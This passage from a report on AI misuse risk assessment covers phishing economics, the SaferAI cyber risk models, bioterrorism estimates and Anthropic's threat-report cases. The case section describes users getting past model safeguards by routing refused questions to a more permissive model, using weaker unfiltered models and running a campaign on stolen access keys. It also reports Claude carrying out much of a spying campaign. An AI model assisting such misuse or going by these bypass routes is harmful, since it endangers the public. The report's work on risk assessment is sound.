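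|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | 112 | 37% | 74% with an expert method |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% personalised | 54% by experts, 12% ordinary scam |
| *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing* | 7,741 | 10.0% personalised, 3.7% generic | 24.2% personalised (100 people), 4.1% generic |

In the large study, people still wrote much better personalised emails than the model did, but a scammer might use the model anyway because each click costs less. If handmade emails take 34 minutes each at the Russian wage, and sending any email costs a cent, as in the 2024 study, a click costs about $12.70 by hand and 40 cents with the model. A generic email costs about 27 cents a click, because the same text goes to everybody. Personalising is therefore worth the extra cost when the attacker has a limited list, such as the staff of one company, and wants more of them to click. An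 attacker who has millions of addresses and doesn't care who answers may not bother.

More personal detail doesn't always make an email much more convincing, either. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated the most personalised emails only 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised on a 100-point scale. However, they were reporting what they would do, not responding to emails in their own inboxes.

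### What attackers can do with the savings

An attacker who saves money can keep it or spend it on more attempts, and more attempts are worse for the public. If each attempt costs a fifth as much, an attacker with a fixed budget can make five times as many, and the number of victims may rise fivefold even if the success rate stays the same.

Cheaper attacks also reach poorer targets. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain this with a simple equation:

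value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing it

An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to prepare than one on a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software, and obscure programs are safer than their weak security would suggest. Suppose an attack on the small program would bring in $20,000, or $2 per user. Nobody will bother if it costs $50,000 to prepare, but at $5,000 it makes a profit of $15,000.

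The same reasoning applies to the attention each victim gets. Criminals who break into thousands of computers usually treat all their victims alike, for example by locking their files and demanding a ransom. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model could instead read each victim's messages and find whatever that person would pay most to keep private. They tested part of this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A model found about twice as many passwords as a standard tool, with fewer false alarms, but it was more expensive, at $60 to $100 compared with $1.50. The extra expense would be worthwhile only if each password was worth more than about 40 cents.

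*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) makes a similar argument about extortion. Average payments had passed $2 million by 2025, and gangs preferred large victims. The researchers' prototype carried out an attack for about $0.70 in model fees, and they think a cost this low would make small victims profitable. They did not observe this happening, and the $0.70 doesn't cover collecting or laundering the payment.

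Lower costs can also bring in new people. The $16,000 needed to build a phishing tool would deter most beginners, but if its maker sold it to 100 groups, each would need to pay only about $160 to cover the cost.

### Where lower costs change little

Some criminals already have very cheap labour. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend people online for weeks and then persuade them to put money into fake investments. Gangs in Southeast Asia run these scams from guarded compounds, largely with trafficked workers. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 87% of the staff did scripted text conversations, work that a model can do.

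Even so, insiders said that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. The 87% measures headcount, not spending. If, for example, the 261 people who chat cost $300 a month each and the other 39 cost $3,000 a month each, chatting accounts for only 40% of the payroll.

Models were already capable enough for the gangs to use. In a week-long experiment, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with a person and with a model that they believed was a person. At the end, 46% installed a harmless app when the model asked them to, compared with 18% when the person asked. The human partners had only six hours of training, so real scammers would probably have done better. In an uplift study, this result would look alarming, while in a wage comparison from the same period, the gangs would seem to have little reason to switch to a model. Neither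 is enough to forecast whether they will. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread because models will get cheaper and because police can raid a building full of workers much more easily than they can find a program. In the cost formula, raids increase D for the human workforce, so a gang might switch before a model becomes cheaper than its workers.

The scam also has a step that insiders thought too important to automate. Once a victim trusts the scammer, a senior specialist takes over to extract the money, and others launder it. If those specialists are already busy, cheaper conversations will let them choose better victims but won't add many victims in total.

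The email fraud group could run into the same limit. Suppose it spends $3,000 a month on 100 exchanges that cost $30 each, and 3% end in a payment, so it gets three payments. If a model cuts the cost to $6, the group can hold 500 exchanges and get 15 payments. If the cost then falls to $3, it can get 30. But if the criminals who move the money can handle only four payments a week, the group can collect only about 17 a month, so the second cut helps it much less than the first. The group might respond by choosing richer companies, in which case losses would still grow, or by offering the money movers a larger share. If an assessor sees the money movers' fees rising, that is some evidence that writing emails no longer limits the fraud.

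## Combining the evidence into an estimate of risk

A model may bring in more fraudsters, let each of them make more attempts, make each attempt more likely to work, or lead to larger thefts. An assessor with some evidence on each of these can combine it in one equation:

annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

Take 1,000 fraudsters who each make ten attempts a year. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) If 1% of attempts work and each success costs the victim $20,000, the expected loss is

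1,000 × 10 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $2 million a year.

Now suppose a model brings in 20% more fraudsters, lets each of them make 50% more attempts, and raises the chance of success by 20%:

1,200 × 15 × 0.012 × $20,000 = $4.32 million a year.

The loss more than doubles, although no single change is larger than 50%. The changes are also hard to detect one at a time. Researchers would need about 43,000 people in each group to reliably tell a 1% success rate from a 1.2% one, according to the sample-size formula for uplift studies.

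Multiplying the four numbers is much easier than finding values for them that anyone has good reason to believe, both for a world with the model and for one without it.

### Six steps from a scenario to a number

In December 2025, SaferAI published one of the few fully worked-out procedures for combining evidence into an estimate of risk. Murray and colleagues describe the method in six steps. A companion report by much the same team, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

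The first step is to choose the scenarios. The nine scenarios range from an amateur's phishing campaign to espionage by a leading state. They include two pairs in which the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to see whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets.

In the second step, the assessor turns each scenario into a risk model containing the four factors in the equation. The chance of success is the most complicated factor, so the team divides it up using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' objectives, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. The attacker has to achieve every objective in the risk model, but there may be several ways to achieve one. Suppose a gang has a 30% chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If it can try both, and the two are independent, its chance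 of getting in is

0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 44%.

If it has to commit itself to one route, its chance is at most 30%.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, using past incidents, police and industry statistics, and an expert's review. The data are poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. The team checked that a reviewer was really examining the figures by planting three false estimates, with false reasons, among the 12 probabilities it sent him. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the team tested only one person.

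The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI system that can inform the estimates. The team used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team decided against uplift studies, which it found too expensive and too quickly out of date, and incident reports, which it found too scarce.

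In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. In the sixth, a computer simulation combines the estimates and shows how uncertain the total is.

### How the survey and the simulation work

When a group discusses a number, its members can drift towards the answer of whoever spoke first or sounds most confident. A Delphi survey is designed to limit this by having experts answer separately, see one another's answers without names, and then answer again. In SaferAI's version, they also meet online between the two rounds, with experienced forecasters running the discussion.

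For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. For example, an expert might estimate that a gang with a certain AI system would complete a step 30% of the time, with a range of 15% to 50% and 80% confidence in that range. If a colleague gives the same range but is only 50% confident in it, the simulation spreads the colleague's estimate more widely.

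This takes a lot of work. The risk model for ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors, and the team chose five levels of difficulty, so a full set of answers would take 50 estimates per expert in each round. To save time, the team skipped steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Nine of the 43 specialists it approached agreed to take part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented security specialists. One human expert then checked the model's figures for implausible values.

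The simulation uses the Monte Carlo method. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. After many repetitions, the results show how likely each level of harm is, if the experts' beliefs are right.

Multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest would exaggerate the uncertainty. In the fraud example, suppose each of the four original figures could be too high or too low by a factor of two. The lowest values multiply to $125,000 and the highest to $32 million, but the four figures are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, most simulated results will fall between about $500,000 and $8 million. The range should be wider if the errors tend to go in the same direction. Using one expert's answers at a time captures part of this tendency, because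 someone who overestimates AI's effect on one factor may well overestimate its effect on the others.

Multiplying best guesses is also misleading, because many quantities can turn out far higher than the best guess but not far lower. Suppose the most likely loss per victim is $20,000, but the true figure could be anywhere from $5,000 to $95,000. For quantities like this, the team uses the formula

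average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

which gives $30,000 here. An assessor who used the best guess would leave out a third of the expected harm.

### What the nine risk models produced

With the AI systems available in October 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It increased the most for amateur phishing, because the estimators thought AI was already useful for writing personalised emails and researching victims. Estimated harm rose further when they assumed an AI system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks.

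In the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage, the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. That is a little odd, since a skilled group can stop using a tool that makes it less effective, and the simulated experts conceded that a top state agency could limit the problem. Murray and colleagues found a second cause. The language model's uncertainty ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. If the model kept the best guess of $20,000 in the fraud example but gave a range of $10,000 to $30,000, the average would fall from $30,000 to $20,000, and the estimated harm would drop by a third with no change in the best guess. It is safer to read these two results as showing no clear uplift than as evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

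A factor that accounted for most of the increase in one scenario could be unimportant in another, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. More gangs were expected to target small companies, but hardly any more to target large ones, so the ransomware scenarios gave no clear sign that AI lets gangs take on bigger victims. If these patterns are right, a developer that measures only the chance of success will miss much of the effect in some scenarios.

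The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a quantity has no upper limit. The disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some answers were also strange. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

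On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and in places the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the model's. The lower figures aren't necessarily wrong. In an earlier comparison by Murray and colleagues, the language model's answers expressed more doubt than people's that solving competition puzzles would help much in real attacks, and that doubt is reasonable. But the model also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one, which makes no sense when the more capable system can do everything the other can.

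So the finding of "seven out of nine" rests mostly on the opinions of one language model. The risk models also push the estimates upwards by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions at this stage, and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities. Even the comparisons need some care, because the odd ranges affected some scenarios more than others.

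### Estimating a harm with no precedent

Cyber crime happens often enough to provide a baseline, though a poor one, but no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) nevertheless converts a hypothetical result from an uplift study into expected deaths. Righetti, who works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

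In a hypothetical case with no new safeguards in place, a trial finds that the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza is ten percentage points higher with AI than without it. A second study finds that AI helps them write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory.

| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Share of about 150,000 biology PhDs with laboratory experience who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
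| Share of about 20 million science graduates | 1% | 11% |
| Share of about 200 million other people | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share of those who could also obtain materials and avoid detection | 67% of PhDs, 26% of others | No change |
| Attempts a year per million capable people (PhDs, graduates, others) | 0.3, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.3, 0.06, 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
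| **People capable of an attack** | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| **Expected deaths a year** | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises 11-fold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newcomers are less likely than biologists to try to cause one. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, using the US government's figure for the value of a life. If AI could also help discover new viruses, his estimate rises to about 52,000 deaths a year.

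Much of the increase comes from assumptions that the trial wouldn't test. Multiplying Righetti's central figures gives a baseline of about 0.16%. Raising only the science graduates' success rate to 11% brings that to about 0.47%, which accounts for roughly a third of the full increase. The rest depends on his assumptions that AI would also help PhDs and people without science degrees, and that more people would try if success looked more likely. Righetti thinks that leaving out this kind of interaction between success and willingness to try could lead to a large underestimate. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to one attempt per million people. When he made both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

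The figures for willingness are the weakest. Righetti compared epidemic terrorism with several other kinds of violence. Past cases of people seeking biological weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million people, while attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested about 0.1. Some of the experts surveyed gave figures far above both, and he thought they might have misread the question. The estimated death toll is based on natural pandemics and depends heavily on the worst ones. Most of the averages he compared were between one million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million when he left out pandemics that killed more than 100 million.

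He reports wide ranges for this reason. The baseline of 2,000 deaths has a 90% range of 146 to 35,000, and the estimate with AI has a range of about 1,200 to 305,000. The central figures are medians, so half of the simulated results were higher, and extreme results pull the average above the median. If the baseline results follow a log-normal distribution (a skewed curve), their average is about 8,000 deaths a year, four times the median. An assessor who weighs costs against benefits should ask for the average.

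Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the estimates and gave their own. The group's median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Some of them disagreed so strongly about individual factors that their 90% ranges didn't overlap.

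### Asking for the risk directly

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability directly, without estimating each step in the chain. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

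These figures aren't directly comparable with Righetti's, because the survey set a higher death toll and didn't limit the culprits to lone attackers. He also co-wrote the survey and used some of its answers in his own estimates, so the two studies aren't independent.

The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By their forecast, these two measures would remove about 90% of the increase above the baseline, but nobody has measured the effect.

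Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast then implied a risk of 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people later that year in connection with the Active Site laboratory trial, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even with a definition that included accidents and outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The second group had different members and may have been more sceptical. People may also give a milestone more weight when they are asked to imagine it than when it has happened. Either way, an assessor shouldn't put the risk at 1.5% just because AI has passed the test.

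The second group also disagreed widely. A quarter of its members put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. After learning that the trial had found no significant uplift, 26 people lowered their forecasts, 30 did not change them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a future trial in which models raised novices' success fivefold, the group roughly doubled its estimate of the risk, so its members evidently saw laboratory skill as only one of the barriers.

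### Objections to putting numbers on risk

Critics of quantification often complain of false precision. Someone who reads "14,000 deaths a year" will probably remember the number and forget that the range runs from about a thousand to 300,000. Rounding also affects the estimate. Righetti based the 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic on three judgements of 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 16%, and rounding this up to 20% adds a quarter to the expected deaths. An assessor can reduce the problem by always giving the range and using broad bands, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year". Murray and colleagues mention a method by other researchers that uses such bands.

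The experts' lack of track records is harder to fix. Nobody has a history of accurate predictions about AI-enabled epidemics, and knowing the subject may help less than one would hope. Before the Active Site results came out, the median virologist predicted that 40% of the novices with models would complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that these groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. Still, it would be unwise to give virologists' forecasts extra weight merely because they know more virology.

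*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a 2026 workshop had similar doubts about whether expert surveys suit such a new and technical field. Few people understand both AI and the relevant danger, and their time is expensive, so participants were strongly interested in testing language models as substitutes, though concerned that these have had little validation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that language models come close to the accuracy of human crowds on resolved forecasting questions. This is more reassuring for forecasts about elections than for those about epidemics, where there may never be enough cases to check the forecasts against. A better test is to have both people and language models predict the results of uplift studies before publication, which Murray and colleagues hope to do with their own risk models.

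The equation can also give the wrong answer when its factors are linked, and the number of fraudsters may be linked to their chance of success. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, AI barely helps, and 1,000 fraudsters succeed in 1% of their attempts. In the other, it helps a lot, and 3,000 fraudsters succeed in 3% of their attempts. An assessor who averages each factor separately gets 2,000 fraudsters and a 2% success rate. If each fraudster makes ten attempts and each success causes a $20,000 loss, the expected loss is $8 million. But the loss is $2 million in the first case and $18 million in the second, so the correct average is $10 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Righetti includes it only as a judgement about how many more people would try.

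SaferAI's choice of indicators has dated quickly. It deliberately picked benchmarks that were still hard for AI, but Claude's score on Cybench rose from about 20% to more than half during 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in 2026, scored close to 100% and began to exceed the limits of the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Once AI systems can solve every task, a risk model based on those tasks gives every system the same estimate, however much the systems differ in real attacks. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a 2026 post with replies to readers, SaferAI says that relying on two benchmarks is probably its main limitation. Some experts had objected that the task they were shown had little to do with the step they were estimating. For example, neither benchmark tests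 whether AI can deceive people, although the phishing scenario depends on it. SaferAI is working to add other evidence, such as tests on simulated networks.

SaferAI's nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cyber attacks, and within each one the team assumes for simplicity that attackers can succeed only by the routes in the risk model. If nobody attempts a kind of attack today, its baseline is zero and any percentage increase leaves it at zero, so the assessor has to estimate the new number of attackers from scratch. Extreme losses are also easy to miss, because experts give ranges for the average harm and may not have rare disasters in mind. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such disasters separately.

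### What numbers are good for

Defenders of quantification accept most of these objections, but reply that the same weaknesses affect a verdict like "moderate risk", where they are harder to see. Suppose one assessor expects losses of $2 million a year and another $20 million. If both wrote down their four factors, they may find they agree on everything except the number of fraudsters, which a police analyst might be able to settle. If they had written only "moderate" and "high", they could argue for a long time without discovering this. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing figures that they don't want anyone to act on directly.

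The reply is a convincing case for writing estimates down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate. Righetti points out that the scholars Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Stating the factors shows where two people disagree, but they may disagree about a question that no available evidence can answer, such as how many people would like to start an epidemic. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to narrow down that number.

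Numbers also make it possible to check a prediction, at least for common harms. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses from ransomware and losses stay flat, something in the model is probably wrong, although better defences could also explain the result. This check is nearly useless for epidemics. At an annual risk of 0.15%, the chance of ten years without an attack of this kind is 98.5%, and at 1.05% it is still 90%, so ten years without an attack would hardly help anyone choose between Righetti's two estimates.

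A qualitative judgement is better when a numerical estimate wouldn't affect the decision. If a model can't do any part of the dangerous work, or a safeguard costs almost nothing, months of expert surveys would be wasted. A qualitative judgement is also better when the estimate's range is so wide that it supports every option, or when experts can't agree on the steps of the attack, since they would then be estimating the probabilities of different events. For a new kind of attack with no baseline, a description of what would have to happen may be all that anyone can justify.

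In between, it makes sense to use both. Righetti draws on earlier research on terrorism, which recommends simple models with a written discussion of the threat. For invoice fraud, an assessor might estimate losses in dollars and describe in words how banks are likely to respond. For an epidemic, the assessor should rely more on the written part, and the numbers are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. The written part still has to be specific enough to turn out wrong. "Moderate risk" is too vague to check, but someone could check the judgement "We don't expect amateurs working alone to get past the laboratory stage with this model, and we would reconsider if one in ten did so in a trial."

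## Checking the assessment against misuse that has been observed

Once a model has been in use for a few months, an assessor can compare the threat model with the misuse that has occurred. For each case, the assessor needs to know who misused the model, what they used it for, how much harm they did and how often this kind of misuse happens. Each answer bears on a different part of a threat profile, so a mismatch shows which part to correct. Suppose the email fraud profile describes a group that uses a model to write to accounts staff, but the police keep arresting groups that use one to imitate the boss's voice. The assessor would then keep the actor in the profile and correct the task.

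Frequency and severity are much harder to establish than the other two. Measuring frequency requires an estimate of how many offenders went uncaught, and measuring severity requires tracing the harm to victims, who may not know that a model was involved.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | What people asked the model to do, sometimes before any attack | What happened afterwards, and any use of other companies' models or models that people run themselves |
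| Police and security agencies | Who the offenders were and what the victims lost | Unreported crimes, and often whether the offender used a model |
| Studies of criminal forums | What people who trade in criminal tools think of AI | Groups that don't post, and whether the boasts are true |
| Incident databases | The range of harms across countries and years | Most of what the press didn't cover |
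| Journalism | Accounts from victims and from people who have left criminal or armed groups | How typical those accounts are |

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examines how interested cybercriminals are in generative AI and whether it helps newcomers learn. The researchers use CrimeBB, a collection of underground forum posts held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, and search board names, thread titles and posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". This should find people who talk about AI, in communities ranging from video game cheats to romance scammers, but it will miss a fraudster who uses a chatbot every day and never mentions it.

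Several records can also come from a single observation. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which its model Claude carried out much of the attack. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques now has an entry for it, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which cites Anthropic's account. An assessor who found the campaign in the catalogue, in Anthropic's report and in two newspapers might think four sources had confirmed it.

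Better corroboration comes from someone who saw the same events from a different position. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing hotel guests' data through the hotel's Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group using that method. Both companies have therefore reported the technique, but only Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do.

If two sources find cases independently, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many cases both missed. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer identifies 40 fraud groups, the police identify 30, and six appear on both lists. The developer has found six of the 30 groups known to the police, or a fifth. If it has found a fifth of all groups, the total is about

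40 × 30 / 6 = 200,

and 136 of those groups are on neither list. Biologists count wild animals in much the same way. The method fails if the lists aren't independent. Developers pass information to the police, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. If the developer mostly catches beginners while the police mostly catch large gangs, the overlap shrinks and the total comes out too large.

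### The fullest case record

Anthropic's report of September 2026 is the most detailed public record of how people misuse a language model. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Distillation here means secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers. Distillation harms Anthropic more directly than it harms the public, though the company argues that models trained this way lack its safeguards.

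Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one of its cyber cases, for example, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and companies that supplied their software in the spring of 2026. The activist tried 42 targets and got inside at least 14. The stolen data included records of party members and donors. The activist combined it with tens of millions of records from other breaches and published a search engine on the dark web, where visitors could look up people connected with a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so those customers paid for it and the traffic appeared to be theirs.

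By all three standards this looks like a large uplift, since a single person did what we might expect of a small team. But nobody knows what the same person would have done without Claude. The activist might have attacked five organisations instead of 42, or used the free hacking software that was already available. Anthropic says that its cases would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an informed opinion about the alternative, which Anthropic hasn't measured as an uplift study would.

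Anthropic also concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators used to associate polished operations with states and crude ones with amateurs. If Anthropic is right, threat modellers can no longer assume that a lone activist will use crude methods or attack only a handful of targets. Sophistication may still help identify attackers, however, since Anthropic linked the hotel Wi-Fi group to Russian intelligence partly through its methods, along with its choice of targets.

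### What the biology cases show

In the five biology cases, the users were working scientists, not the novice who appears in most biological threat profiles. They were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and they got access through resellers or by disguising their location. Their research was dual-use, and several of them worked on state-backed projects. Anthropic doesn't claim that the users intended harm.

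One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous animal virus. Filters blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's better models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic describes the models' help as mainly "clerical assistance" with data analysis and study design. "Clerical" is a slightly odd word for study design, but the general conclusion is believable because these models can't do expert biology and the researcher already had training and a laboratory.

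In another case, a stronger model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unblocked. Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, but the people on these projects were experts working on new compounds.

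Blocking a request didn't always stop the user, either. One unauthorised platform served dozens of life scientists, and its operator set it up to send a more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. Assuming in a threat profile that a ban will stop a state-backed researcher is therefore too optimistic.

These cases are decent evidence that state-backed scientists want to use American models, but hardly any evidence about novices, who may be rare, may have given up at the first refusal, or may be using something else. Anthropic says the cases don't show that a biological threat assisted by Claude is imminent. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, which shows how unusual the published cases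 are.

The report mostly has no such totals to compare with the notable cases that Anthropic picked. Suppose a developer investigates 10,000 malicious accounts, and one in 1,000 belongs to a lone attacker doing the work of a team. The developer would have ten striking cases to publish. These would show that such attackers exist, but readers couldn't tell whether they made up a thousandth of the total or half of it.

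Anthropic's own interests may also have affected which cases it chose to publish. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. A company in that position may want to look vigilant but not dangerous, and it isn't obvious which way this would bias the selection.

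### Counting techniques instead of telling stories

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed Anthropic's data more systematically. It examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue SaferAI used in its risk models. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

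Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare. Two thirds of the accounts (560) used it to develop malicious software, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Preparation was also the most expensive phase in Google DeepMind's survey of famous attacks, so help at that stage could save an attacker a lot. The pattern shifted a little between the first half of the year and the second, as tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%.

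Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100 by adding, rather than multiplying, scores for the actor, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. A hypothetical account that scored 30 for the actor, 40 for the model's contribution and zero for impact would total 70, whereas multiplication would give zero. Adding makes sense for a security team that wants to catch people before they harm anyone, but the resulting scores don't measure expected harm and are therefore unsuitable for the risk equation.

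The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, or from about 50 to 128 for every 100 low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding the riskier accounts while getting no better at finding the rest. That seems a lot for six months, so at least some of the increase is probably real. But the 832 accounts were only those with enough detail to classify, and this selection could also have favoured busier attackers in the second half.

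An attacker's technical skill and number of techniques were both poor guides to risk. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it statistically accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). The group behind the spying campaign disclosed in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out mainly because its software let Claude carry out one stage after another by itself. The catalogue had no category for that, so an assessor who compared attackers only by their techniques would have missed it.

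### Studies that found less than people feared

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on the six-step framework, and Arvind Narayanan reviewed cases from the 2024 elections in a database kept by WIRED magazine. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections, although many commentators had expected AI-generated fakes to flood the campaigns.

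Both sources are incomplete, because WIRED collected only cases that people had noticed and Meta counted only what fact-checkers had rated on its own platforms. Still, Anthropic's evidence from 2026 is consistent with theirs. One French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone appears to have engaged with them. Among Anthropic's nine influence cases, state media carried the operations with the widest genuine audiences, including one on a radio station in the Central African Republic, so these operations already had a way to reach people before they used a model.

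Research on cybercrime communities also found limited enthusiasm, at least early on. Sophos, a security company, examined four criminal forums for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023). On two, it found only about 100 posts about AI, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency, and many of the people discussing AI were sceptical. When Sophos looked again in January 2025, most were still sceptical. In the same month, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* concluded that state-backed groups were using its Gemini model to work faster but had not developed new abilities with it.

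Most of the apparent contradiction between these findings and Anthropic's comes from their dates. In 2023, the forum members were discussing chatbots. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had used Claude Code, a tool that carries out programming work by itself and didn't exist until 2025. Google's findings also changed within the year. By November 2025, its *AI Threat Tracker* described malicious programs that query a language model while they run.

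The studies also describe different people. Forums are full of beginners and small traders, who have good reason to complain about a tool that doesn't work for them. Anthropic's report is about the few who got the most out of its models. Both kinds of study could be right if most criminals are getting very little from AI while a small number get a great deal.

The one real disagreement is over Anthropic's advice that defenders assume any motivated attacker now has the abilities described in its report. That advice will look exaggerated if forum research from 2026 and later keeps finding that ordinary members try these tools and fail.

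### What came sooner, later or in another form

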